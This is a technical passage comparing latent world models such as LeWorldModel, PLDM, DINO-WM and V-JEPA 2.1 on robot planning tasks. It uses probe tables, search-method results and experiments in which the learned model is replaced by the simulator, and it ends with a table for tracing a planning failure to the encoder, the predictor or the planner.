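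### LeWorldModel against PLDM

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM, an earlier JEPA that also learns its encoder from pixels but uses seven loss terms to LeWorldModel's two. In TwoRoom, linear probes predicted the agent's position with a correlation of 0.996 for both models, and LeWorldModel matched or beat PLDM on every probe measure. But PLDM planned better than LeWorldModel, and so did DINO-WM, whose linear-probe correlation was only 0.824.

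Maes and colleagues conclude that the representation is equally informative and that the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the dynamics model or the planning procedure. They also suggest that the high-dimensional Gaussian imposed by training doesn't suit such a simple world and leaves the latent space less structured. Both explanations could be true if latent distances mislead the planner, as Singh found on TwoRoom for goals 100 steps away. But Maes and colleagues tested goals 25 steps away, where Singh's reproduction seldom failed, so the gap to PLDM may have another cause.

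On the robot-arm task, the probes separate positions from velocities and rotations. The table gives correlations for two-layer probes.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Gripper position | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Joint velocity | 0.386 | 0.536 | 0.852 |
| Gripper rotation | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.917 |
| Cube rotation | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.304 |

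Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing such models, measured planning success on this task at 86 per cent for DINO-WM, 72 for LeWorldModel and 62 for PLDM. DINO-WM's velocity and rotation scores may not explain its lead, since PLDM scored better than LeWorldModel on velocity but planned worse. DINO-WM's encoder also processes still images, so its velocity probe was probably using something that correlates with speed. This could be the arm's pose, which may show the stage of the movement because a scripted controller collected the data.

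The platform's results also include a baseline policy that imitates recorded actions without forecasting anything, and it succeeded 84 per cent of the time on the same task. Reaching LeWorldModel's 72 per cent therefore does not require a world model, although LeWorldModel's planner had to use forecasts to get there.

#### The same model with another search

Changing only the search can alter both the success rate and the comparison between models. On the block-pushing task, Maes and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy method with three methods that follow the gradient of the cost:

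| Search method | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 96% | 78% |
| Adam | 84% | 80% |
| RMSProp | 67% | 49% |
| Plain gradient descent | 26% | 5% |

LeWorldModel's lead is 18 points with the cross-entropy method and 4 with Adam, and the 4-point lead is within the variation between runs. The ranking on the robot-arm task also depended on the computing budget. DINO-WM was slightly ahead with the usual planner settings, but LeWorldModel was well ahead when both had the same budget, because its forecasts take much less computation.

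Forecast error was a poor predictor of which plans would succeed. The *stable-worldmodel* experiments compared errors for successful and failed block-pushing plans at four levels of difference from the training data. Errors grew with that difference, but the ranges for successes and failures largely overlapped at every level. In another test, changing the background colour cut LeWorldModel's success rate from 51 to 6 per cent. The encoder is the most likely cause, since the physics had not changed, but confirming this would require a probe on the recoloured frames.

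### When perfect forecasts are not enough

Alrasheed and colleagues set out to find which part limits planning. They trained predictors with the same architecture and 3.75 million parameters on the latents of five frozen encoders: the four above and DINOv2. Their main diagnostic doesn't require the model to complete a task. It takes an expert's next five control steps at some point in a successful run, adds 100 random alternatives, and scores each sequence by how close its forecast comes to the frame the expert reached L steps later:

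J_L(a) = min over k = 1 to 5 of [1 − cos(ẑ_{t+k}(a), z_{t+L})]

The expert percentile is the share of random sequences that score better than the expert's. The best value is 0, and chance gives 50. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which the average percentile is at most 10.

The range was ten steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2 and five for the other encoders, while the tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps. Alrasheed and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, mostly with V-JEPA 2.1:

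| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Predictor 81 times larger | Better forecasts, but the range stayed at 10 |
| Training on forecasts of 20 steps instead of 5 | The range stayed at 10 |
| Euclidean distance instead of cosine | No encoder's range grew |
| Ten times as many candidate plans | Still no successes in 60 trials on three failed tasks |
| Planning 20 steps ahead instead of 5 | Percentile for a target 20 steps away fell from 33 to 0 |

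Only a longer imagined plan extended the range beyond ten steps. For example, suppose an agent must detour around a wall to reach a goal 2 m away. The wall is halfway to the goal and has a gap 3 m to one side, so the route through the gap is about 6.3 m long. If the agent moves 0.5 m per step, a five-step plan towards the gap ends about 2.7 m from the goal, while walking straight to the wall ends 1 m from it. A planner that picks the plan ending nearest the goal would therefore choose the wall, even with perfect forecasts. With 13 steps, the plan could cover the whole route, and the planner would choose the gap.

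To check that prediction errors were not causing the failures, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, which makes no errors. With five-step plans on 16 tasks, the success rate using the simulator was 92 per cent for targets five steps away and 41 per cent for targets 20 steps away, compared with 76 and 40 per cent using the learned model. Perfect forecasts therefore made little difference when the target was well beyond the end of the plan.

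This doesn't entirely rule out the learned predictor as a source of failure, because the simulator version also scored plans differently, by the true distance of the hand, gripper and object from the target. On a subset of eight tasks, with five-step plans and targets 20 steps away, the simulator version succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for the learned model. Perfect forecasts can't explain the worse result, so the choice of distance probably does. When the plans also covered 20 steps, the simulator version reached 55.0 per cent and the learned model 36.9 per cent, and some of that gap may be due to prediction error. A cleaner test would render each simulated outcome as an image, encode it and use the same latent distance in both versions.

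The other experiments show how much the planner's setup contributes. All used V-JEPA 2.1 on the 16 tasks.

| Planner's target | Steps imagined | New observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the completed task | 5 | None after the first | 23% |
| Image of the completed task | 5 | Every step | 30% |
| Image of the completed task | 30, same computation | Every step | 47% |
| Image of the completed task | 30, six times the computation | Every step | 52% |
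| Expert's frame five steps ahead | 5 | Every step | 76% |

Every row uses the same world model, so a paper that reported only the first row would give a very different impression of it than one that reported only the last. The last row also depends on an expert having already done the task.

The ranking of encoders also depends on the test. DINOv2 came first of the five with five-step plans and random alternatives. When the plans reached the target 20 steps away, all five encoders ranked the expert's plan against the random alternatives almost perfectly. Replacing those alternatives with slightly altered versions of the expert's actions separated the encoders again, but now V-JEPA 2.1 came first and DINOv2 fourth.

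### Finding the part at fault

Planning success is most informative alongside the other two scores. The table lists the most likely fault for each combination of scores and an experiment to test for it.

| Probe on real frames | Decoded forecast | Planning | Most likely fault | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, even with a light probe | Poor | Poor | Encoder | Plan from the simulator's true state |
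| Good | Poor | Poor | Predictor | Replace forecasts with encoded images of the simulated outcome |
| Good | Good | Poor | Planner's distance, plan length or search | Change each one and keep the model |
| Good | Poor | Good | None that matters for this task | Rerun with an untrained predictor |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The probe, or the choice of quantity | Fit another probe, or probe for what the task needs |

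In the first row, the decoded forecast gives little information about the predictor, as in Cheung and He's test on the robot-arm task. LeWorldModel's failures on distant TwoRoom goals fit the third row. Calling these failures a planner fault is partly a matter of convention, though, because the encoder produced the misordered distances.

A predictor can also be faulty despite a good forecast score, because testers usually measure the score on recorded actions. A planner searches through thousands of unusual actions and picks those with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to find ones the predictor gets wrong. This may have happened in the *stable-worldmodel* experiments, where TD-MPC2, trained only on recordings, succeeded in 12 per cent of block-pushing trials. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner chose actions unlike any in the data, which led to wrong forecasts. Testers can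 check for this by running the chosen plan in the simulator and comparing the result with the forecast. If the two differ, the predictor is at fault. If they match and the task still fails, the plan had the outcome it was chosen for, so the fault is in the planner's distance measure or its target.
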